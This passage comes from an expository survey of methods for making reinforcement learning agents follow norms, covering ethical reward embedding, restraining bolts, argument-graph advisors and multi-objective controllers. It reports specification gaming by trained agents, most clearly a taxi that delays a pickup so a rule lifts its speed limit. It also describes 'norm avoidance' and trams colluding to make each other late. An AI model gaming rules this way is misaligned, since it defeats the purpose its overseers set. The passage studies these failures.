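Neufeld faced the same choice in Pac-Man and took the cautious option, counting any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost. For a robot arm in a shared workspace, if the rule is meant to keep people's hands from being hit, it is natural to apply it to the whole cube along its entire path. If the centre cell is merely reserved storage space, only the place where the cube comes to rest may matter. The text of the law does not settle which purpose applies. Waldner and colleagues note that legislators would not normally consider the question, and engineers are not normally held responsible for answering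 it. They propose that each rule come with the measurement its drafters had in mind. The drafters of the drone's playground rule would then have to specify whether "entering" means that the drone's centre crosses the fence or that a rotor does, and at what height.

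## Rewards designed so that the best policy follows the rules

A designer may be unable to run a rule prover beside an agent or repair its policy if another company builds and trains the agent, but may still control the environment in which the agent learns, including its rewards. In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) asks how to set those rewards so that an agent that only maximises reward will behave ethically. The thesis collects papers written with Maite Lopez-Sanchez, Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar and others, and borrows from mechanism design, a branch of economics. For example, an auction designer cannot change what the bidders want, but can choose rules under which their self-interest leads to a good result.

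Fixed penalties did not work for the two-route drone because its rule allowed a crossing probability of up to 0.2, and no penalty reliably made the best policy cross with exactly that probability. Rodríguez Soto sets a different goal, which a fixed weight can achieve. The agent should be as ethical as its environment allows, and then as good at its task as it can be within that constraint.

### Separate rewards for the task and for ethics

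Rodríguez Soto represents a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms that forbid actions and an evaluation of how praiseworthy actions are. The normative reward R_N is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and the evaluative reward R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. The mission reward R₀ is separate from both.

A policy is ethical if it maximizes both the expected total of R_N and the expected total of R_E. Requiring both stops an agent from making up for broken norms with good deeds. An ethical-optimal policy earns the most mission reward among the ethical policies. Neufeld also uses the terms "ethical" and "ethical-optimal" for policies of the Pac-Man agent, whose single ethical reward comes from a rule prover.

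Under this strict standard, a policy that collects 95 per cent of the possible ethical reward does not count as ethical. Rodríguez Soto replies that if some good deeds are optional, the designer should leave them out of the ethical reward, but concedes that a looser definition is worth studying. The definition also assumes that one policy can be best on both rewards. If a robot can deliver urgent medicine only by crossing a private garden, the most praiseworthy policy breaks a norm, so no policy is ethical. The thesis excludes such cases by appealing to the principle that "ought" implies "can".

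The agent then learns from a single reward:

R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

Rodríguez Soto calls the choice of w the ethical embedding problem, and proves that a solution exists whenever the MDP is finite and has an ethical policy. Any deterministic policy that is not ethical earns less total ethical reward than an ethical policy does, so a large enough w makes it the worse of the two. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so a single w can be large enough to rule out all the unethical ones. The MDP also has a deterministic optimal policy, which must then be ethical. All ethical policies earn the same ethical reward, so the optimal ones are those with the highest mission reward.

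### Calculating the weight

Suppose an agent has only three policies, with these total rewards:

| Policy | Task | Ethics | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compromise | 7 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| Ethical | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 20 |

The ethical policy scores higher than the selfish one when the weight w exceeds 1. A designer who compared only those two might choose 1.5, but at that weight the compromise policy scores 13 and the ethical policy 12.5. The ethical policy has the highest score of the three only when w exceeds 2.

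For every rival policy, w must be greater than the extra task reward the rival earns divided by the ethical reward it gives up. This ratio is 5/5 = 1 for the selfish policy and 2/1 = 2 for the compromise. Rivals that are almost ethical are therefore the hardest to rule out. If the compromise scored 4.99 on ethics, w would have to exceed 200. A car that can reduce the gap it leaves for a pedestrian by any distance, however small, has infinitely many such rivals, and there may be no weight large enough for all of them. This is why the proof requires a finite MDP.

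The algorithm in the thesis avoids comparing every policy by first computing the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for some weight. It does this with a version of value iteration that handles all the weights at once. It then picks the policy with the most ethical reward and solves for the weight at which this policy beats all the others on the hull. With n policies on the hull, this takes about n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration.

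The calculation requires the transition probabilities, although the agent can learn without them. It also produces the ethical-optimal policy, which the designer could install directly in their own agent. Redesigning the reward is therefore mainly useful for agents that someone else trains, which is one of the reasons Rodríguez Soto gives for the approach.

### Garbage in a narrow street

The main test case is the Public Civility Game. An agent walks down a narrow street to its destination and finds garbage in its way. It earns 20 points at the destination and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. Throwing the garbage at another agent costs 10 points of normative reward, and pushing it into a bin earns 10 points of evaluative reward. The algorithm finds three policies on the convex hull:

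| Policy | Task | Norms | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Push it aside without hurting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The weight must be greater than 0.7, because at exactly 0.7 the last two policies tie. There is therefore strictly no minimum weight, although *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes it as the minimum value that still guarantees ethical optimality. Rodríguez Soto suggests 0.71. The agent then learned to use the bin through Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience.

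The threshold depends on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. The values in the table fit a discount factor of 0.7, with the agent arriving after three, four and five steps. With a discount factor of 0.5 and the same timings, the threshold rises to 1.1, so at the suggested weight of 0.71 the agent would earn the most reward by pushing the garbage aside and leaving it in the street. Rodríguez Soto presents the approach as robust to agents whose preferences and learning algorithms the designer cannot control. But the designer still has to know an agent's discount factor and its mission reward, or choose a weight large enough for every agent that might turn up.

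An earlier paper in the thesis puts two learning agents in the street and sets both the penalty and the reward for using the bin to 10 by hand. In the original game, an agent that behaves uncivilly towards a civil one earns 6.38 on average, while the civil one earns 4.37. If both are uncivil they earn 5.45 each, slightly more than the 5.30 they earn if both are civil. Civility therefore doesn't increase the agents' rewards even when both are civil, and its benefits are a cleaner street and less violence.

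Rodríguez Soto and colleagues trained the pair 300 times in each of three versions of the game:

| Rewards | Steps per trip | Trips in which an agent is hurt | Garbage ends in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| Task and penalty for violence | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| Task, penalty and reward for using the bin | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty removed the violence and accounted for nearly all the extra time. Getting the remaining garbage into bins added only 0.03 steps per trip.

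### A chatbot that should not interrupt

Another chapter of the thesis, with Eric Roselló-Marín as first author, applies the method to a chatbot that surveys people about the video game *Pong* while they play it. At each moment, the chatbot can either wait or ask one of its 12 questions about topics such as enjoyment and visual design. Its mission reward is 1 point for each valid answer. Its moral value is respect, which means not disturbing a player who is engaged in the game.

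The normative reward is −2 if the chatbot asks while the player is engaged, gets a slow or invalid answer, or waits when the player is not engaged. The evaluative reward is 1 for a quick, valid answer that interrupts nothing. The researchers treated a player who was moving the paddle as engaged. They estimated the transition probabilities from 500 games with a simulated player and obtained a threshold of 0.49237 for the weight. They set the weight to 0.5 and trained the chatbot for 1,000 games.

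They compared the respectful chatbot with one trained on the mission reward alone. The respectful chatbot took longer to learn, but it asked far fewer questions during play and put most of its questions in the menus between levels. It also received valid answers to a higher share of its questions, so its respectful behaviour did not harm the survey.

Part of this result was built into the simulated player. It skipped 30 per cent of the questions it considered during play and only 5 per cent in the later menus, so any survey agent would do better to wait for a menu. The other chatbot probably failed to learn this because, with a discount factor of 0.7, a likely answer now is worth more than a likelier one several steps later. Its state also left out how many questions remained, so it could not account for skipped questions being lost for good.

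The penalty for waiting seems to belong to the task of collecting answers rather than to respect, since a polite interviewer who says nothing has not wronged anybody. Including it makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from respect. The chosen weight is also only 1.5 per cent above a threshold that the researchers calculated from estimated probabilities, so a small error in those estimates could put the true threshold above 0.5. The player was a program, so the experiment does not establish whether people would find the chatbot respectful.

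### Restraining bolts

The rewards in these examples depend on the current situation, but many rules depend on what happened earlier, and some apply only after another rule has been broken. Neufeld argues that most work on ethical reinforcement learning, including the thesis's approach, suits small sets of obligations and prohibitions that never conflict.

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, show how to reward an agent for following rules that depend on past events. The title refers to a device in *Star Wars* that restricts what a droid can do. The designer writes the rule in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. An algorithm translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and moves between a fixed number of states. The automaton finishes in an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies the formula.

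The windy-grid drone's rule about inspection makes a small example. If the drone may enter the playground only after visiting the checkpoint, three automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | If the drone enters the playground | If it reaches the checkpoint | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not inspected | moves to "violated" | moves to "inspected" | Yes |
| Inspected | no change | no change | Yes |
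| Violated | no change | no change | No |

The bolt adds the automaton's current state to what the learner observes, and gives an extra reward when the automaton is in an accepting state. The drone can then act differently before and after the inspection, which the policies in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's search could not do. The method can use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm because Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi proved that learning with the enlarged state is equivalent to the original problem with its history-dependent reward.

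In the basic definition, the agent earns the reward at every step where the run so far satisfies the rule. The drone satisfies the inspection rule from take-off, so it would earn more by staying in the air. De Giacomo and colleagues solve this with a label that becomes true only when the run is over. A designer can include this label in the formula so that the drone earns the reward only once, at the end of the trip.

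The bolt can also use information that the agent does not have. In one example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It has the guests' locations, but not their identities or ages. The rule is to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt tracks identities, ages and what each guest has received, and passes on only the state of its automaton. The bolt needs no model of the party or the robot, only a rough idea of the size of the robot's own rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, the robot can still learn to follow the rule as far as possible.

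"As far as possible" leaves room for failure. The robot cannot predict how an action will affect compliance with the rule until it has tried it, so it has to break the rule against serving alcohol to minors while it learns, preferably in a simulation. It may learn not to take beer to the table by the window because children sit there. If the children change tables, that lesson no longer helps, and the automaton detects the mistake only after the robot has made it.

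The automaton also needs much more memory as rules grow. To ensure that each of 20 guests has exactly one drink, it has to track who has already had one, which takes more than a million states. The designer still has to choose the size of the extra reward. De Giacomo and colleagues treat the choice of a scaling factor as outside the scope of their paper.

### Penalties for broken norms

Rewarding compliance with duties that follow a violation can encourage more violations. A robot rewarded each time it makes proper amends can earn more by offending more often. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) changes the bolt so that it penalizes violations instead of rewarding compliance.

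The holiday cottage example shows why this works. Suppose the penalty is 5 for having a fence and another 3 if it is not white. The total penalty is then 0 for no fence, 5 for a white fence and 8 for any other fence. The agent's best option is to have no fence, and if there has to be one, it should be white. Neufeld's earlier training method could not make this distinction. In their case studies, Neufeld and colleagues report that the new bolts were effective for contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations with a time element.

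The numbers are again hard to choose. Suppose the car must either hit a cyclist or swerve across a solid line and leave too small a gap. If the two rules against the swerve each carry a penalty of 1, the penalty for hitting the cyclist has to be above 2. But if the car stays across the line for ten steps and the bolt penalizes each one, the penalties for swerving total 11 before discounting, and the penalty for hitting the cyclist has to be higher still. The right value depends on details of the road that the designer may not know in advance.

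In a summary for the robotics news site Robohub, Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to find the penalties by trial and error, which is especially awkward when norms conflict. They add that the agent needs retraining whenever a norm changes, and that the method is poorly suited to guaranteeing that optimal policies break the norms as little as possible.

Their 2025 follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan), combines bolts with multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). It treats each norm as a separate objective and introduces "ordered" bolts, which are meant to remove these limitations. Separate objectives make it possible to ask how much weight each norm needs, as the ethical embedding does for one moral value. Rodríguez Soto had named handling several ranked values as a next step. For a ranking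 to hold, the penalty for breaking a higher norm must outweigh everything the agent could save on the lower ones, which for the car means everything it would lose by swerving. Tulcan's diploma thesis, *Built to Behave* (2026), continues the work on bolts with applications such as clinical and factory robots in mind.

### What a reward cannot express

All these methods give the agent a single number as its reward at each step. Makarova and Abbas cite proofs that a single reward cannot capture some common goals. A rule of equal treatment is a simple example of such a goal.

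A care robot visits two residents, Ann and Ben, one after the other. It can give each a long or a short visit, and the length of one visit does not affect the other. The rule is that both residents get visits of the same length. There are two fair policies (both long, both short) and two unfair ones (long for Ann only, long for Ben only). Suppose the reward for each visit depends only on who the resident is and how long the visit lasts. The two fair policies together contain one long and one short visit to each resident, and so do the two unfair ones, so each pair earns the same total reward. If both fair policies earn the maximum, the unfair ones must earn it too.

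Rewarding only long visits would make every optimal policy fair, but it would also discourage giving everyone short visits, which the rule allows, and the mission reward could no longer determine whether the robot has time for long visits that day. Adding the length of Ann's visit to the state, which is the memory a restraining bolt supplies, solves the problem because the reward can then penalize the robot if Ben's visit is a different length.

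Memory does not help with every rule. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a survey of the field from an ethical point of view, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) explain that some Pareto-optimal policies are not best under any weight. If the compromise in the three-policy example scored 7 on the task and 2 on ethics, and the rule required at least 2 on ethics, only the compromise and the ethical policy would satisfy the rule, and the compromise would earn more on the task. But no weight would select it, because it would need a weight above 1.5 to beat the selfish policy and below 0.67 to beat the ethical one. The ethical embedding always finds the most ethical policy, so it cannot be used to find one that only meets a required level of ethics.

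Deschamps and colleagues also discuss a truck that delivers for two clients and should neglect neither. If the truck picks one client at random for each run, it is fair on average, but the other client gets nothing on each run and may end the contract. If the truck keeps track of which clients it has served, it can be fair on every run. As with the playground rule, the designer has to decide whether the requirement applies to each run or to the average.

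Discounting causes a further problem for rules that should hold forever. Suppose a warehouse robot can cross a busy hall once, with a 10 per cent chance of injuring somebody, and then work in an empty room for good. It can also stay in a corridor where it has a one in a thousand chance of injuring somebody at every step. If it stays long enough, an injury is practically certain. But with a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted number of injuries is 0.1 for crossing and 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 for staying. Staying therefore has the better normative total, whatever the size of the penalty, and counts as the ethical policy in Rodríguez Soto's sense. A discount factor above 0.99 would reverse the order here, but any discount factor below 1 leads to the same mistake if the risk per step is small enough.

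### What a learner can find from samples

A designer could avoid discounting by asking the agent to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. But Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that no algorithm can then guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of interactions unless the formula's truth is settled within a fixed number of steps.

Restraining bolts use finite runs, but these need not have a fixed length. A trip that ends only when the drone reaches the hospital can last any number of steps, and any given amount of training can miss a rare trap along the way. If the designer ends every trip after at most 200 steps, whether the drone followed the rule is settled by then, so the rule falls in the learnable class. The two-agent civility game has a limit of 20 steps.

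Discounted rewards are learnable because the learner can ignore the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after step 200 accounts for less than 0.004 per cent of the total weight. In the earlier example of two actions, one with a tiny chance of reaching a goal and the other with the same chance of reaching a trap, the discounted values hardly differ. An agent that picks the wrong action is therefore still nearly optimal, and the guarantee holds even if the agent eventually ends up in the trap.

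### An optimal policy and a trained one

The ethical embedding guarantees that every optimal policy is ethical, but it does not cover an agent whose training stopped short of the optimum. Rodríguez Soto states this limit and restricts the guarantee to tabular methods, which store a separate value for each action in each state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and none of its algorithms has a proof that it reaches the optimum.

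The usual proof that even tabular Q-learning reaches the best policy requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. It also requires the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts an estimate, to shrink over time. The survey chatbot trained for 1,000 games with the rate set to 0.7, so each new outcome moved the estimate 70 per cent of the way towards it. When the player answers at random, such estimates keep fluctuating.

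Small errors matter because the weight is just above its threshold. In the civility game with a weight of 0.71, using the bin scores only about 1 per cent more than pushing the garbage aside. An agent that gets within 1 or 2 per cent of the best score, which would normally count as a success, may therefore leave the garbage in the street. The three-policy example has the same problem at a weight of 2.1, where the compromise scores 15.4 and the ethical policy 15.5.

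A larger weight leaves more room for error in training. If training always reaches at least 95 per cent of the best possible score, any weight above 3 excludes the compromise. But as the weight grows, the compromise's score approaches 80 per cent of the ethical policy's, because it earns 4 points of ethical reward against 5. If training can fall more than 20 per cent short of the best score, no weight is enough. For the rival with 4.99 points, the limit is 0.2 per cent. A very large weight also makes the mission reward a tiny part of the total, so the agent may follow the norms but do its job badly.

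The designer usually does not know how close training came to the optimal policy. For example, even after training with the prover's penalties, Neufeld's Pac-Man agent still ate ghosts it could have avoided. The agent's owner can test its policy with a model checker, as in the drone example. A designer who only sets the rewards for other people's agents cannot do this and has to watch how the agents behave once deployed.

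## Advisors for several stakeholders, and agents that avoid norms

In the systems described so far, one designer writes the rules and their exceptions, but in practice several parties may want a say. A taxi company and the police can agree that cars should not stop on the road, yet disagree about whether a taxi may stop there to pick up a passenger. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents π-NoCCHIO, an architecture for training an agent on rules whose exceptions the stakeholders dispute.

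π-NoCCHIO builds on the Jiminy architecture, which takes its name from the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience and which *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) introduced. An agent often has to act within a second, so it cannot wait for people to discuss each decision. Jiminy therefore stores an "avatar" of each stakeholder, a model of that person's or organisation's norms and arguments. In a smart home, the stakeholders might be the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Jiminy compares their arguments, and if that does not settle which actions are allowed, it pools their norms. Only if both steps fail does it apply a rule about whose view takes priority in the situation.

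Like the rule prover in the Pac-Man agent, Jiminy filters actions before the agent takes them and has difficulty with problems several steps ahead. It keeps every stakeholder's model on the device, where other people could read or alter it. Alcaraz moves the reasoning into training. After each action, the advisor (his name for the whole panel of avatars) checks whether the resulting state violates a norm, and the agent learns from the result. The designer can then remove the avatars from the finished product. After an accident, investigators can reconnect them to work out which norms applied, although he thinks this should require a warrant.

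### How an argument graph settles whether a norm applies

In an argument graph, the nodes are arguments and the arrows are attacks. To evaluate the graph, an algorithm accepts every argument with no remaining attackers, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats. An attacked argument can therefore still be accepted if accepted arguments attack all its attackers. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. Mutual attacks can leave some arguments undecided.

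In π-NoCCHIO, the norm itself is one of the arguments. Each norm has its own graph, which combines the relevant arguments and attacks from all the avatars. The agent commits a violation if three things are true:

1. The norm's condition holds in the current state.
2. The agent is not doing what the norm requires.
3. The norm is in the grounded extension, so no exception lifts it.

The advisor then returns −1 for that norm, and otherwise 0.

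In Alcaraz's example, a taxi on duty has stopped on a city road at 16:23. There is little traffic, and a car park with plenty of free spaces is less than 40 metres away. One norm forbids speeding and the other forbids stopping on the road.

| Norm | Taxi company's argument against it | Police's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speeding | There is no traffic | Cities allow no exceptions | Norm applies, and the stationary taxi complies |
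| No stopping on the road | The vehicle is a taxi | There is a parking spot nearby | Norm applies, and the taxi violates it |

Without the car park, nothing would attack the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, and the ban on stopping would not apply. The taxi company's avatar also contains an argument against its own exemption, which applies when the taxi is off duty. The police's avatar contains another, which applies on high-speed roads.

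Alcaraz prefers pooling arguments to taking a majority vote. In a vote, each party would reach its own conclusion, and the police could not change the taxi company's mind by pointing out the car park.

If two arguments attack each other and leave it undecided whether the norm applies, a ranking of the stakeholders removes one of the attacks. If that doesn't settle it, the advisor treats the norm as not applying, which leaves the agent free to act. Many people would want the opposite default for a ban on flying over a playground.

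The ranking has no effect when the graph already gives an answer. Suppose the taxi company added the argument "the passenger is in a hurry" and made it attack the car-park argument. Unless the police's avatar already contained a reply, the taxi could stop on the road again, even if the police ranked above the company. Somebody therefore has to decide which attacks are legitimate. Alcaraz calls his way of exchanging arguments "pretty naive" and suggests adopting rules from research on formal dialogues.

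### Putting the verdict into training

The agent learns two estimates for each action in each state. Q_R is the expected reward, and Q_V is the negative of the expected number of violations. The agent chooses actions by lexicographic selection, as Neufeld's Pac-Man agent did, so it compares Q_R only among the actions with the highest Q_V.

Suppose a customer is waiting near the taxi, the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour, and there is a parking spot nearby:

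| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

Lexicographic selection keeps the two legal speeds and picks 50.

Some designers may find this too strict, so Alcaraz also proposes a relaxed version, δ-lexicographic selection, which keeps every action whose Q_V is within δ of the best. In his example, action a has a reward of 10 and no expected violations, b has a reward of 20 and one expected violation, and c has a reward of 15 and 0.2 expected violations. Strict selection picks a. With δ = 0.3, the agent keeps a and c, and picks c for its higher reward. The margin also stops the agent from discarding a good action because of a tiny error in its estimates.

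However, the margin applies separately to each decision, so with δ = 0.3, an agent that makes ten such choices could accumulate three expected violations. Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions, but this makes the agent's tolerance depend on options it would never choose. At 10 per cent, the margin in the example is 0.1 and the agent picks a. If a fourth action with ten expected violations became available, the margin would rise to 1 and the agent would pick b.

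When runs have a fixed end, he advises not discounting violations, so that a distant but certain violation counts in full. This would avoid the mistake of the warehouse robot that stays in the dangerous corridor.

A human operator can also force a norm on or off. The agent sees this setting as part of the state, and training includes random overrides so that it learns to respond to them. An attacker could misuse the controls, so Alcaraz suggests not letting the operator override the most sensitive norms.

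### Results with the taxi

Alcaraz tested the architecture on a 10-by-10 grid of road, pavement and wall. The taxi loses 1 point for a slow move and 0.5 for a fast one, and earns 100 for delivering a passenger. It can collect a passenger on the road, or at a parking spot for 5 points less. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The speed limit can be lifted if the passenger is late, and a taxi on duty may stop on the road if there is no parking nearby. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes.

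| Version | What changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Basic grid | 77 points out of a possible 79, and the agent learned to avoid violations |
| B | Time without a passenger costs nothing, and collecting one earns 50 points | The full 140.5 points, without violations |
| C | An override enforces the speed limit 10 per cent of the time | The agent obeyed the override |
| D | A short cut crosses the pavement | The strict agent kept off the pavement, while the δ agent took the short cut for a higher reward and one violation |

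The agent missed two points in version A because it could not detect exactly when the morning ended, and took a step back instead of collecting its passenger. In version D, the δ agent had a margin of 1.

These results show that the agent can learn from the advisor's verdicts in a small grid with exact facts. They do not show how much the argument graphs improve on earlier methods, because both agents were versions of π-NoCCHIO. The graphs should not be a computational bottleneck, since one with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took about 6 milliseconds to evaluate.

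### Learning a stakeholder's arguments from past decisions

Someone has to write each avatar's arguments. A manufacturer may be able to pay for this, but most users lack the time or expertise. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, an algorithm that builds an argument graph from records of past decisions. It is meant to find the exceptions to a norm that another method has already identified.

In ARIA, each possible fact about a case, such as "legal crossing = yes", can become an argument. A target argument represents the decision. A helper argument attacks the target, so any argument that attacks the helper supports the decision. To predict a decision, the program removes the arguments that do not match the case and predicts "yes" if the target is in the grounded extension of the remaining graph. The search for a good graph starts with the target alone and changes one attack at a time. It favours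 graphs with fewer wrong predictions and, when those are tied, graphs with fewer attacks.

Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, on six public datasets. He trained on 70 per cent of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten runs. One variant of ARIA also allows arguments to support each other. The figures are percentages of correct predictions:

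| Dataset | SVM | ARIA | ARIA with supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.6 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 96.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5 | 94.3 | 97.0 |

ARIA averages 91.5 per cent and the SVM 89.5, but ARIA leads only because of the heart disease data. On the other five datasets, the SVM averages 95.9 and ARIA 93.9. The SVM's result on heart disease is so low that it may reflect poor tuning, since SVMs are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. ARIA's advantage is that a person can read the graph and see which facts led to a prediction.

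A seventh dataset, MM-delta, does come from the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Alcaraz describes it as a processed subset of the survey's data, although one passage calls it "MM-complete". It has 200 cases with five attributes each. Three attributes compare the numbers of people, children and animals harmed in the two outcomes, and two record whether the people spared in each outcome were crossing legally.

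ARIA predicted 98.4 per cent of the test decisions correctly, both with and without supports. The thesis gives no SVM figure for comparison. If this dataset was split like the others, the test set had only about 60 cases. People disagree about these dilemmas, so such high accuracy also suggests that the 200 answers were unusually uniform.

In one scenario, the car can spare two people who are crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally. ARIA's graph favours sparing the two, because they are crossing legally and the number of children is the same either way. But the data record only which outcome harms more people, so the graph would give the same answer if fifty people were crossing illegally. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, instead gives reasons different weights, which could let a strong reason outweigh a weak one.

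A graph learned this way describes how people decided, which may not be how they think a car ought to decide. If the data mix two communities with different views of a norm, a single graph may represent neither. Alcaraz leaves separating such groups to future work. He also tested ARIA and π-NoCCHIO separately, so the experiments do not cover the whole process from past decisions to a trained agent.

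### Complying on paper

The taxi got a perfect score in version B, but in a problematic way. It put off collecting its passenger until the evening, when the rules counted any passenger as late and lifted the speed limit, and then it drove fast. The score fits nine fast moves after a pick-up at the parking spot (100 + 45 − 9 × 0.5 = 140.5). Within the speed limit, the same trip would have earned 136.

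*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" for following the formal rules while defeating their purpose, often by bringing about an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed outside for walks. In another example, Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, but he may eat an orange ghost next to him to protect himself. An agent that earns points for eating ghosts then has a reason to seek out the orange ones.

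*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues) defines disobedience as intentional norm violation. Norm avoidance is harder to detect because there is no violation to count. A model checker would also miss it, since the formula "always, if the taxi is speeding, its passenger is late" is true of a taxi that waits until its passenger is late and then speeds.

Better drafting would fix this case, for example by counting a passenger as late only when the taxi did not cause the delay. Alcaraz doubts that designers can generally rely on careful drafting, because conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in computing.

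His formal definition applies to one step, in which the agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′. The step is norm-avoidant if an exception has lifted a norm, the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid, and it lacks a sufficient excuse. The definition lists two conditions that can excuse the agent:

- Something other than the agent lifted the norm, and no path that complies with the norm leads to the agent's goal.
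- The exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

To apply this, the agent needs to know whether it lifted the norm itself. Alcaraz holds it responsible if another available action had a lower expected chance of lifting the norm. He then proposes three sets of priorities for lexicographic selection:

- Lex avoids violations, then avoids breaching norms that the agent itself lifted, and then maximises reward.
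- Lex-C also tries to reach as many goals as possible, and then to comply with lifted norms whoever lifted them, before it considers reward.
- Lex-O has the same priorities as Lex-C, but excuses a breach if the agent lifted the norm on a legitimate path to another goal.

He tested them on six small problems without randomness, each with one norm. If a method rated two paths as equally good, he reported the worse one.

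| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, which lifts the ban on the pavement, and there is no detour | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but there is a longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A home may buy from the national grid only if it uses less shared energy than is optimal | Use the optimal amount and do not buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
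| The same, but the home uses less in order to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only when late, and can make itself late by waiting for more passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is also a goal | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails when there is a detour because the car did not block the road and so is not responsible for the exception. Lex and Lex-C both share energy with the neighbours but then do not make the purchase. Alcaraz thinks the home should be allowed to buy, and recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees.

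The energy-sharing case also exposes a problem in the definition. As written, a step counts as avoidance unless both conditions hold. The home lifted the ban itself, so the condition that something else lifted it fails, and the home's purchase should count as avoidance. The verdicts in the table make more sense if meeting one condition is enough for a step not to count as avoidance.

Lex-O depends on which goals the designer labels as legitimate. If giving the neighbours any energy counts as reaching the goal, a home's agent can gain permission for cheap purchases by giving them a token amount. Alcaraz argues that agents trained with these methods cannot lie about their intentions, but this agent does not need to lie, because the method checks only whether it reached the goal.

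The test for responsibility could also be too sensitive in a random environment. For a drone in wind, nearly every move slightly changes the chance that some exception will apply, so the drone could count as responsible for lifting a norm after almost any choice. Estimation errors would have the same effect.

### Guarantees left to future work

Alcaraz concludes that his strategies eliminated norm avoidance in the experiments, but only some of them did, since Lex failed the detour case. In his chapter on future work, he writes that no existing method ensures that agents do not avoid norms. He tested the strategies only on the six small problems, not on the taxi that waited for the evening.

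He also gives no formal guarantees for the behaviour of agents trained with π-NoCCHIO. He proposes studying which properties hold for different ways of exchanging arguments, evaluating graphs, extracting facts and learning. The taxi used tabular Q-learning, and he has not tested whether the method works with deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks. The architecture needs symbolic facts, such as "on the road" or "parking nearby", and he regards extracting them from raw observations as a major open problem.

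Several agents could also avoid norms together. One tram could hold up another at a junction so that the second is late and therefore allowed to speed, and the second could later do the same for the first. Neither tram would have lifted its own speed limit, so both would pass the test for responsibility.

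## Controllers for people whose priorities differ or are uncertain

The taxi company and the police disagreed about when a rule has an exception, but people can also agree on what matters and disagree about how much each thing matters. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rescue robot that has to reach a victim in a burning city. Everybody wants the robot to travel a short distance and pass few fire zones, but a fire chief may accept a longer detour to avoid fire than the victim's family would.

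### Several objectives and one set of weights

The robot's MDP has a state for each road junction. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. Instead of one reward there are two costs, distance and risk, which the model adds up without discounting because every trip ends. Three deterministic policies are Pareto-optimal. One takes the shortest and riskiest route, and the other two have these expected costs:

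| Route | Road blocks travelled | Fire zones passed |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 6.66 | 1.12 |
| Cautious | 8.89 | 0 |

On a graph of distance against risk, the three policies are the corners of the Pareto front. If the robot chooses at random between two neighboring policies, its average distance and risk lie on the straight line between them.

A person's priorities become two weights that add up to 1, and the best policy for that person minimises

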